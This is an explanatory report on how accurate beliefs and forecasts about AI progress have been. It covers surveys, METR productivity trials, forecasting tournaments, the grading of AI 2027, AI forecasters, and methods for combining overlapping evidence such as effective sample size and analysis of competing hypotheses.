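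The share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 51% in August 2024, 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center (2026), which asked the question in the same form each time. The latest survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so these figures show no measurable change.

American opinion is also a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. In a 2025 survey of 23,216 people in 30 countries by the polling firm Ipsos, which the AI Index cites, 59% thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. Ipsos also found that 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 81% of Singaporeans.

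### Policymakers

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that researchers often group policymakers with chief executives and academics as elites. A finding about elites may mostly describe executives. The paper covers local officials separately, using surveys from 2022 and 2023 about AI's effects and how to govern it. These surveys are a weak guide to what members of Congress believe in 2026, because local officials don't write laws on frontier models and even the later survey came before reasoning models. Officials' views on governance also reveal more about what they want than about which facts they know.

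Where a policymaker gets her information can matter as much as how much she gets. A legislator who looked at evidence on how far DeepSeek V4 Pro was behind the American frontier would have reached different conclusions depending on the source. The developer's own report put the gap at about two months, and CAISI's evaluation put it at about eight. If she had only tried V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on everyday questions, she might have seen no difference.

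To detect this, a survey would have to ask legislators a factual question and where they had learned the answer, not only whether they felt well informed. It would also need a high response rate, since the legislators most likely to ignore a survey about AI may be the ones who know least about it.

### Does using AI correct people's beliefs?

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026. ChatGPT was by far the most common, used by 44%, while 6% used Anthropic's Claude. People usually used chatbots to search for information, which teaches them little about the long programming and research tasks on which frontier models have improved most.

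Chatbot users did only slightly better than non-users on Pew's question about China. They were more likely to say that the United States was ahead (16% against 9%) and less likely to be unsure (28% against 38%), but 36% of both groups thought China was ahead. Using chatbots may not have caused this small difference, because people who use them differ from those who don't in many other ways.

People can also draw the wrong conclusions from seeing AI succeed or fail. In experiments with standardised maths questions, *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) found that people expected AI to struggle with the questions that humans find hard, and revised their beliefs on the same assumption. But the AI's performance was unrelated to how hard humans found the questions. A user might therefore wrongly stop using AI for hard questions after seeing it fail an easy one, or trust it too much on easy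 questions after seeing it solve a hard one.

This result may apply less widely now. METR's time horizons rely on the observation that models fail more often at programming tasks that take people longer, so for at least some kinds of work, how hard a task is for people is a useful guide to how hard it is for models.

The clearest test of whether users judge AI correctly is a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed AI had cut the time by about 20%.

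These developers had used the tools themselves and still got the direction of the effect wrong. One likely reason is that a developer can see how long a task took with AI but has to guess how long it would have taken without it. The trial is also a reason to distrust the twelvefold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, though it can't show how far off they were.

By now the 19% is mainly of historical interest. It describes early-2025 tools in the hands of 16 people who knew their projects well, and its confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published these results the following February:

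| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, original developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer intervals include zero effect. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) warned against social media posts that presented the 18% as a proven boost. METR itself considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

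Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 20 hours without AI, and AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 90% on the other three. If he submits all ten to the trial, the measured saving will be 34%. If he holds back the three on which AI helps most, it will be only 10%. One developer in the trial said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

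METR therefore thinks its figures probably understate the benefit, though it adds that only a minority of developers and tasks were affected. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took, and one developer finished none of the tasks on which he couldn't use AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, found speedups between 5% and 25% under different assumptions, some of which its author deliberately chose to favour high values. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but that the trial is very weak evidence of how much.

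If the estimate for the ten original developers is about right, a developer who said throughout 2025 that AI made him 20% faster was wrong early in the year but roughly right by the end, because the tools had changed. The 2025 trial shows that developers' impressions can't establish whether AI speeds them up, but it doesn't prove that those who report a speedup now are wrong.

### Does telling people about AI change what they believe?

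UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which Anil Menon and his co-author Zhang tested whether people worry more when they hear that AI will affect jobs soon. They divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three read that experts expected job-threatening AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth read no prediction. People who read an early date were not significantly more alarmed than those who read a late one. Taken together, the three groups that read a prediction worried more about job losses than the fourth, but their support for policies such as a universal basic income or job retraining didn't change.

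Menon concluded that Americans' beliefs about automation are "stubborn". The results on dates and policies fit that conclusion, but the extra worry shows that beliefs did move a little. Readers may simply not have believed the early dates, which would have been reasonable, since the dates were predictions, not facts about existing systems.

Information had a larger effect on people who could use it in their work. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) reports an experiment in which German tax advisers received information about automation. The share who planned to adopt AI rose by 9.4 percentage points, or about an eighth. But between April and August 2025 they were about as likely to advertise a vacancy as advisers who hadn't received the information, with a confidence interval from 0.19 points less likely to 0.50 points more. A few months may be too short for a new belief to affect hiring, but the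 result is a reason not to assume that people who change their survey answers will also change their decisions.

A message can also change beliefs without making them more accurate. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that a short video changed which mental abilities people thought language models had, even though the models were the same whichever video people watched. An experiment on informing the public therefore needs a question with a known answer, so that researchers can tell whether people learned something or were only persuaded.

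These experiments don't show how long any change lasts. The researchers behind the videos ran their study again nine months later, which tested whether the effect could be repeated but not whether it had lasted in the first viewers. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compares people's views before and after a single reading session, so it can detect an immediate shift but not whether that shift lasts. To measure that, researchers would have to question the same people again weeks or months later.

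## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Researchers can check beliefs about today's AI against existing evidence, but they have to wait to check a forecast. Many predictions about AI are so vague that people would still disagree about whether they came true. Some forecasters did record exact questions and probabilities, and enough of the answers are now known to judge their accuracy.

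### Turning a claim into a question

The claim that "AI is speeding up" is almost impossible to disprove, because anyone who believes it can find something that is growing faster than before. People also mean different things by it. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a disagreement over whether AI that automates AI research would transform the economy or have much smaller effects.

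To be scorable, a forecast needs a date, a probability, a named source that will settle it, and a rule, set in advance, for what happens if the measure changes. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gave an 85% probability that an AI system would score over 90% on SWE-Bench Verified by the end of August 2026. A forecast like this should also specify whose test counts, because CAISI's scores on that benchmark tend to be lower than other testers'.

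Definitions can matter even more. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction, then defined "powerful AI" precisely enough that the prediction could be proved wrong. It put the chance of the prediction coming true under that definition at about 6%.

Forecasters easily forget to specify how a question will be resolved if the thing it measures changes. One question in a survey about 2025 was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of how dangerously persuasive its models were. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk framework that April, so the question was never resolved.

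The table turns "AI is speeding up" into three questions about 2027. The probabilities are only examples.

| Question | Probability | What settles it | If the measure changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the top score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rise by more than 14 points during 2027? | 60% | The index on 31 January 2028 | Use the newest version of the index for both dates |
| Will the longest 50% time horizon grow more than tenfold during 2027? | 40% | METR's central estimates | Drop the question if METR gives no central estimate |
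| Will an outside assessor report that Anthropic's models improved faster in 2027 than in the year to October 2026? | 35% | A report published by 31 March 2028 | Having no report counts as "no" |

The first two thresholds are close to recent rates, since a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. A "yes" would mean that progress had become even faster. The third probability is low because a "yes" requires both that Anthropic speeds up and that an assessor gets access and reports it. A forecaster who gives the first a 70% chance and the second a 50% chance should answer 35%.

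### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and others superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers when the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

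The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to the outcomes of four questions about AI. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
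| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups expected slower progress on all four, and the superforecasters were further off. But the superforecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50.

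Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that assumed the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. The questions suited these rules, because many were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. Even so, an outsider with no expertise could have matched most of the participants by assuming that current trends would continue.

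An earlier contest produced similar results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on the site Hypermind underestimated progress the most. Machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters still expected too little progress. Steinhardt's own forecasts were among the best calibrated, as were those of the community on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public events.

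### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters predicted benchmark results more accurately in a survey that the website AI Digest ran around the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts of the survey's 421 participants with the actual outcomes.

| Measure | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
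| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These results don't show that people in general had become better at forecasting AI. Most participants came from AI Digest's newsletter and its followers on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They also forecast only a year ahead, while participants in the 2022 tournament forecast up to three years ahead.

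Even this group expected only about half the revenue that the companies reached, partly because the survey's starting figure was several months old. But many participants also assumed that revenue would double or triple, and tripling even the up-to-date figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

The participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI reports that all three ratings rose. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge skill, but the participants found OpenAI's risk ratings harder to predict than most benchmark scores.

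### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through a panel called LEAP. In late 2025 it asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

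The experts had apparently been wrong by five years, but a reader pointed out in a comment that GPT-5.2's score was based on only 15 hard problems, of which it had solved five. Its true success rate on such problems could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 62%. The website also changes its problems over time, and the answer to the forecasting question can't fall below 33% even if later models do worse on the new problems. If forecasters overlooked that rule, their answers would have been too low even if they had judged the models correctly.

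The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon provide better evidence. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked respondents to predict the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

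The median expert would be right only if the horizon grew by just another 10% in almost eight months. If it kept doubling every four months, it would pass eight hours in October and reach nearly 12 hours by the end of December. The median expert expected it to pass eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028. The October and December figures are extrapolations, but the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November for the 50% horizon makes the panel's forecasts look much too low.

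### Grading "AI 2027"

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over the work of improving AI during 2027. Early the next year, the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the story's predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The project later raised its estimate to about 75%, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gave a range of roughly 70% to 90% that August.

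Pace here means actual progress divided by predicted progress. In the story, the best score on SWE-Bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, which is a pace of about a fifth. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story.

At 65% of the story's pace, an event that the story places $t$ months after publication would take about $t/0.65$ months. An event predicted for April 2027, 24 months after publication, would happen around May 2028. At 75% of the pace, it would happen in December 2027. These dates assume a constant pace, but the project expects slower growth in computing power and staff to delay events further.

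*AI 2027* graded its own predictions, which involved many choices. Seven of the 15 measurable predictions were about computing power. To keep these from dominating, the project averaged within each category first and found that progress had moved at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%. The project chose the method that made its forecast look less accurate, which is a reason to think the grading wasn't simply self-serving.

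Other choices are harder for outsiders to check. The forecasters had published a graph of time horizons with an error in it. Progress was at 66% of the predicted pace when measured against the line on that graph, but at 104% when measured against the line their model actually implied. They also gave a grade of 17% to the prediction about how much AI speeds up research. One of them explained in a reply on Second Thoughts that this grade was low mostly because they had changed their minds about how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

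The authors judged most of the story's descriptive predictions to be on track, but some of those were vague. For example, the story predicted that companies would update their models "frequently". The authors counted the faster pace of releases as a success, but one reader had taken the word to mean every day or week. A clearer prediction was that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The authors thought this looked wrong and put the lead at no more than two months.

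The grade also can't measure how well calibrated the authors are, because a story has no probabilities attached. Co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Adding detail makes a story more useful for planning but less likely to come true exactly.

### Dates that move without being settled

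Metaculus has two long-running questions about when general AI will arrive. When the stricter one opened in 2020, the community's median date was around mid-century. By 2023 it had moved to the early 2030s. In July 2026 it was October 2032, and the median for the easier question, about "weakly general AI", was August 2028. Neither question has resolved, so nobody can score the forecasts yet.

A forecaster who expects to move her predicted date earlier next year should move it now. A date that moves steadily in one direction therefore suggests that forecasters are repeatedly slow to respond to evidence. A single large change after a surprising new model is much less suspicious, because a sensible forecaster would react the same way.

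The median expert on the LEAP panel gave a much later date, 2050, assuming that general AI arrives this century. But LEAP's demanding definition requires a system to outperform a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The outcome also depends on a future vote of the panel, so people who expect the same technology could give different dates if they expect the panel to vote differently.

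Forecasts of how people will vote are easy to misread. Another LEAP question asked what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. An answer of 20% for "rapid" means that the forecaster expects one panellist in five to choose it, not that there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. According to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute changed its report after critics objected to how it had presented the answers.

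### Predictions that came too early

Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts erred in both directions. In "What 2026 Looks Like", his 2021 description of the next five years of AI, he expected AI to beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but it did so in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that hadn't appeared by April 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Scott Alexander, the Kokotajlo co-author who wrote that post, was praising the forecast overall and had no obvious reason to invent a miss.

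One reason for the difference could be that developers can work directly on winning a game, whereas propaganda spreads only if people choose to use AI for it and audiences pay attention. The AI Digest survey partly fits this explanation, because its participants expected public concern about technology to grow far more than it did. But they underestimated revenue, which also depends on what people choose to do, so real-world effects don't always arrive later than forecasters expect.

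Some predictions about capability also came too early. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. These are famous unsolved mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. None of the models solved one. In summer 2026, leading forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. Alexander counts this among their underestimates of AI progress. The prize rules require mathematicians to have accepted a proof for two years, so a forecaster needs to specify whether an announced proof is enough.

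### How many independent tests?

The tournament's four AI questions seem to show that experts forecast AI much better than superforecasters. If we treat each group as a single forecaster and assume the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities multiply to about 1 in 32,000 and the experts' to about 1 in 500. The results would then favour the experts by a factor of 65.

But the outcomes probably weren't independent, because larger training runs and better reasoning methods can raise scores in mathematics, general knowledge and reading at the same time. In the extreme case, where one breakthrough determines all four outcomes, the chance of all four is the chance of the least likely one. That is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, a ratio of 3.7, which still favours the experts but far less strongly than if the outcomes were independent.

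The same problem affects larger sets of questions. If the scores on $n$ questions have an average correlation of $\rho$ with each other, they contain about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.3, 40 questions are worth about three independent ones, and even 1,000 are worth only 3.3. At 0.1, 40 questions are worth about eight. Asking about a sixth or seventh benchmark therefore teaches researchers much less than asking about a different subject, such as regulation or the price of chips.

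This makes it hard to know what to conclude from years of underestimates. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, some experts suggest treating the misses from 2022 to 2026 as "one big correlated failure", and would expect later forecasts to be more accurate. Others think there is a flaw in the usual method of starting from how often similar things happened in the past and adjusting slightly. Both explanations fit the data so far, but forecasters kept making similar misses after seeing the earlier ones, which favours the second.

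Success on short-range questions may also be weak evidence of good long-range judgement. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, so the results couldn't show whether the pessimists or the optimists were more credible.

Some of the tournament's other questions resolve in 2030, but they may not help much either. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one, because both groups expected that outcome.

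*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent forecasting tournaments with questions that resolve in 6 to 24 months. These could at least show which kinds of forecaster are doing well while there is still time to use the information.

### AI systems as forecasters

In 2025 the forecaster Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters. The economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one to two years (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, October 2025). So far, Cowen's prediction looks more accurate.

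Metaculus compared a team of its best human forecasters with a team of the best AI systems in four consecutive quarters, from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The humans scored higher every time, though in one quarter the difference was small enough to be due to chance. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which summarises these comparisons, reports that top human forecasters were still ahead of individual AI systems in May 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

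Two results later in 2026 suggested that AI had caught up sooner. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, based on its test of forecasts about future events. On 5 September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

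Neither result proves that AI is as good as the best human forecasters. The institute found several models "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters, which can mean they are equally good or there isn't enough data to tell them apart. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how the same people would do on today's questions. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but anyone can check the dates of the human forecasts.

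Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found a different problem, which is that forecasters can match the market's score on some ForecastBench questions by copying its price. These questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters see the market's price before they answer. Of the 527 human and AI forecasters on the leaderboard in August, none did better than the price once Dominus had corrected for the number of tests. An AI system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

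The Metaculus Cup covers only about four months, and its entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares recent tournament results to exhibition matches, although its author works with an AI forecasting company and could have presented them as more impressive. The winning system, a hobby project built in less than 150 hours, beat four start-ups that had raised over $15 million between them. Luck could have played a part, and most of the skill may come from the large language models that all the competitors use.

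Even with these doubts, forecasts made by AI systems are useful because they are cheap and fast. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one company's AI system produces a forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars. A legislative aide could use it to estimate the chance that Congress will pass a bill by a certain date.

Outsiders should trust AI forecasters less on AI progress, since Alexander reports that they have underestimated it just as people have. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told him that instructing the AI to assume fast progress doesn't help, because it then gives higher numbers for every question about AI without working out what fast progress would imply. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, such as how a new law would change the chance of an accident. It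 is preparing a new test of such questions.

Long-range forecasts are harder to test because researchers would have to wait years for the answers. They could test an AI system on questions about the past instead, but its training data may include the outcomes, and telling it to ignore them doesn't work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study in which models told to ignore the outcomes had Brier scores that differed by 52% from those of models whose training data didn't include them. A fair test needs a model trained on no information from after the date of the question.

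## How can overlapping and conflicting evidence be combined?

Sources can overlap, just as forecasting questions can. Someone who reads the same claim about an AI developer in five places may have fewer than five independent pieces of evidence, because the writers may have copied each other or relied on the same document. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

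Suppose $n$ sources estimate the same quantity. Each estimate has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $r$. The variance of the average is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)$$

An average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent sources would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the formula that also applies to correlated forecasting questions:

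$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Five reports whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 carry about as much information as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or 1.5, independent reports. The second report adds the equivalent of a quarter of an independent report, and the fifth adds only 0.04. If one report has a typical error of 10 points, averaging five independent reports would cut it to 4.5, but averaging these five cuts it only to 8.2.

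### Tracing a figure to its source

In November 2026, many outlets reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that they were improving 1.9 times as fast.

AP wrote a story about METR's report, and ETV Bharat and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* carried largely the same text. In Argentina, Infobae and Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gave the same figures in almost the same order. Both wrote that staff felt "up to" 12 times faster, whereas The Indian Express, which wrote its own account of the report, gives 12 as the average. When two articles share an unusual detail like this, one writer has probably drawn on the other, or both have used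 the same text.

One estimate can also depend on another even when the numbers differ. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprinted METR's report in German with a preface by an editor, Patrick Wood, who keeps his own estimate of how long AI capability takes to double. He shortened that estimate from 3.1 months to 3.0 because of the report. Anyone who took his 3.0 months as support for METR's 1.9 would be counting METR twice.

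METR estimated the trend from index scores that Anthropic supplied, including scores for models that nobody outside the company could test. An error in the scores would affect METR's estimate and every article about it, so all these articles should count as one source on the size of the speedup.

News stories that repeat a report can also lose detail. AP compared Anthropic's pace with "a year ago", but METR's comparison period runs from March 2024 to October 2025. A news story adds evidence when its reporters find something new. For example, NDTV quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement makes it less likely that METR misread the data, but it isn't an independent check on the data.

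### When different models agree

In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins argued that scientists can trust a result more if several models with different simplifications all lead to it. Every model of a complicated system contains some falsehoods, but if the result stays the same when the falsehoods change, it probably doesn't depend on them. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to instruments, experiments and other ways of finding things out. He called a result robust if people could reach it in several independent ways.

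The two estimates of DeepSeek's research costs overlapped even though they relied on evidence from different developers. The power estimates for OpenAI's site at Abilene drew on several methods.

The main difficulty in combining evidence is that different methods may share errors. Suppose three methods each have a 20% chance of wrongly supporting a claim. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8%. If there is also a 10% chance that they share a false assumption that makes all of them wrongly support the claim, that chance rises to almost 11%, and adding a fourth method of the same kind would barely reduce it.

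Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober raised this objection against Levins in 1993. If scientists knew that at least one of their models was true, any result that all the models implied would also be true. But they usually know that every model is false in some way. The models may then agree because they share an assumption, and their agreement provides no evidence about whether that assumption is true.

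Levins replied that the models should share a core that scientists already have good reason to believe, and differ in the parts that scientists doubt. If the models cover most of the plausible alternatives for the doubtful parts and still agree, the result depends only on the core. This is a good defence of the method, but the result is then only as credible as the core, which needs separate evidence.

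Kwa's argument that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic shows why shared assumptions matter. His economic models all gave similar results, but they all relied on a line of code being worth as much as before. A reader objected that AI lets his own team test more product ideas, but that good ideas turn up about as often as before.

Another comment shows how much that assumption matters. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, they could produce only twice as much code, because the other work would take up all their time. Anthropic reported eight times as much. So either the other work limits output less than this assumes, or much of the new code is worth less. If the average line were worth a quarter of what it used to be, the eightfold rise would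 be only a twofold rise in useful code.

METR's estimate of 1.9 has a similar weakness. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 as METR varied its analysis. Every value is above 1, so the conclusion that progress sped up depends less on the choice of method than the figure of 1.9 does. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

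### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have a formal procedure for weighing conflicting evidence, called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described it in his 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. He wanted to stop analysts from picking a favourite explanation early and then looking only for evidence that supports it.

An analyst first lists all the reasonable hypotheses, then the evidence, including things she would expect to see but hasn't. She puts both in a table and, taking one piece of evidence at a time, marks whether it is consistent with each hypothesis. Evidence that fits all of them equally well can't help her choose, so she sets it aside. She then tries to reject hypotheses rather than confirm them, and favours the one with the least evidence against it. Finally, she checks whether her conclusion depends on a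 few doubtful items, reports how likely each hypothesis is, and lists future events that would change her mind.

Applied to the faster rise in Anthropic's scores, the table might look like this:

| Evidence | AI is speeding up research | Anthropic trained one unusually large model | The index exaggerates the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview scored well above the old trend | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
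| Later unreleased models kept up the faster pace | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| METR ruled out faster growth in training compute | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| The speedup falls to 1.4 with all developers included | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |

Todd had reason to consider one large model as an explanation in the spring, because Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times larger. The table gives good reason to reject this as the whole explanation, but it can't separate the other two hypotheses. The last row favours the idea that the index exaggerates, but the marks are too coarse to show this. They also don't show that both marks against the large model come from one assessment.

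ACH can also conflict with Bayes' rule because it ignores how probable each hypothesis was initially. Suppose one explanation starts at 90% and its rival at 10%, and the only evidence is twice as probable under the rival. An analyst who counts evidence against each hypothesis would switch to the rival. By Bayes' rule, the first explanation still has an 82% chance of being right.

American and British government handbooks recommend the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), but researchers have seldom tested it. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use ACH or work as they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a person belonged to, given the size of each tribe and how common various traits were in it, so the correct probabilities were known. The analysts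 trained in ACH didn't follow all its steps, and were less likely than the others to use the sizes of the tribes. The evidence on whether ACH reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and there were signs that it could make judgements less consistent.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) reported in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* that the ACH group's probabilities were less coherent and slightly less accurate than the other group's. Both papers analyse the same experiment, so their unfavourable results come from a single test of ACH.

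*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reports a new test of ACH, with 227 participants and evidence from sources of varying reliability. This was a fairer test because ACH is meant for uncertain evidence, but its users again did no better than people without a technique. Other studies are slightly more favourable. In 2008, Paul Lehner and colleagues found that ACH reduced confirmation bias among people who had never worked as intelligence analysts, but not among those who had.

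These experiments used short tasks and supplied the hypotheses, so they couldn't test whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise miss. An outsider can reasonably use the table to list alternatives, but shouldn't derive her probabilities from it.

### Simpler practices

Averaging has better support, and part of the support is mathematical. If $t$ is the true value and $\bar{x}$ is the average of $n$ estimates $x_i$, then

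$$(\bar{x}-t)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-t)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the estimates minus a measure of how much they differ. If the truth is 100, estimates of 80 and 130 have an average squared error of 650, but their average, 105, has a squared error of 25. Estimates of 130 and 150 average 140, which is further from the truth than 130. Averaging therefore couldn't correct the American estimates of Soviet missiles, which were all far too high.

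In the experiment with the 50 analysts, Mandel and colleagues found that accuracy improved substantially when they adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged across analysts. This method doesn't require the analysts to learn anything. The median forecast in the 2022 forecasting tournament was also much more accurate than the typical participant's.

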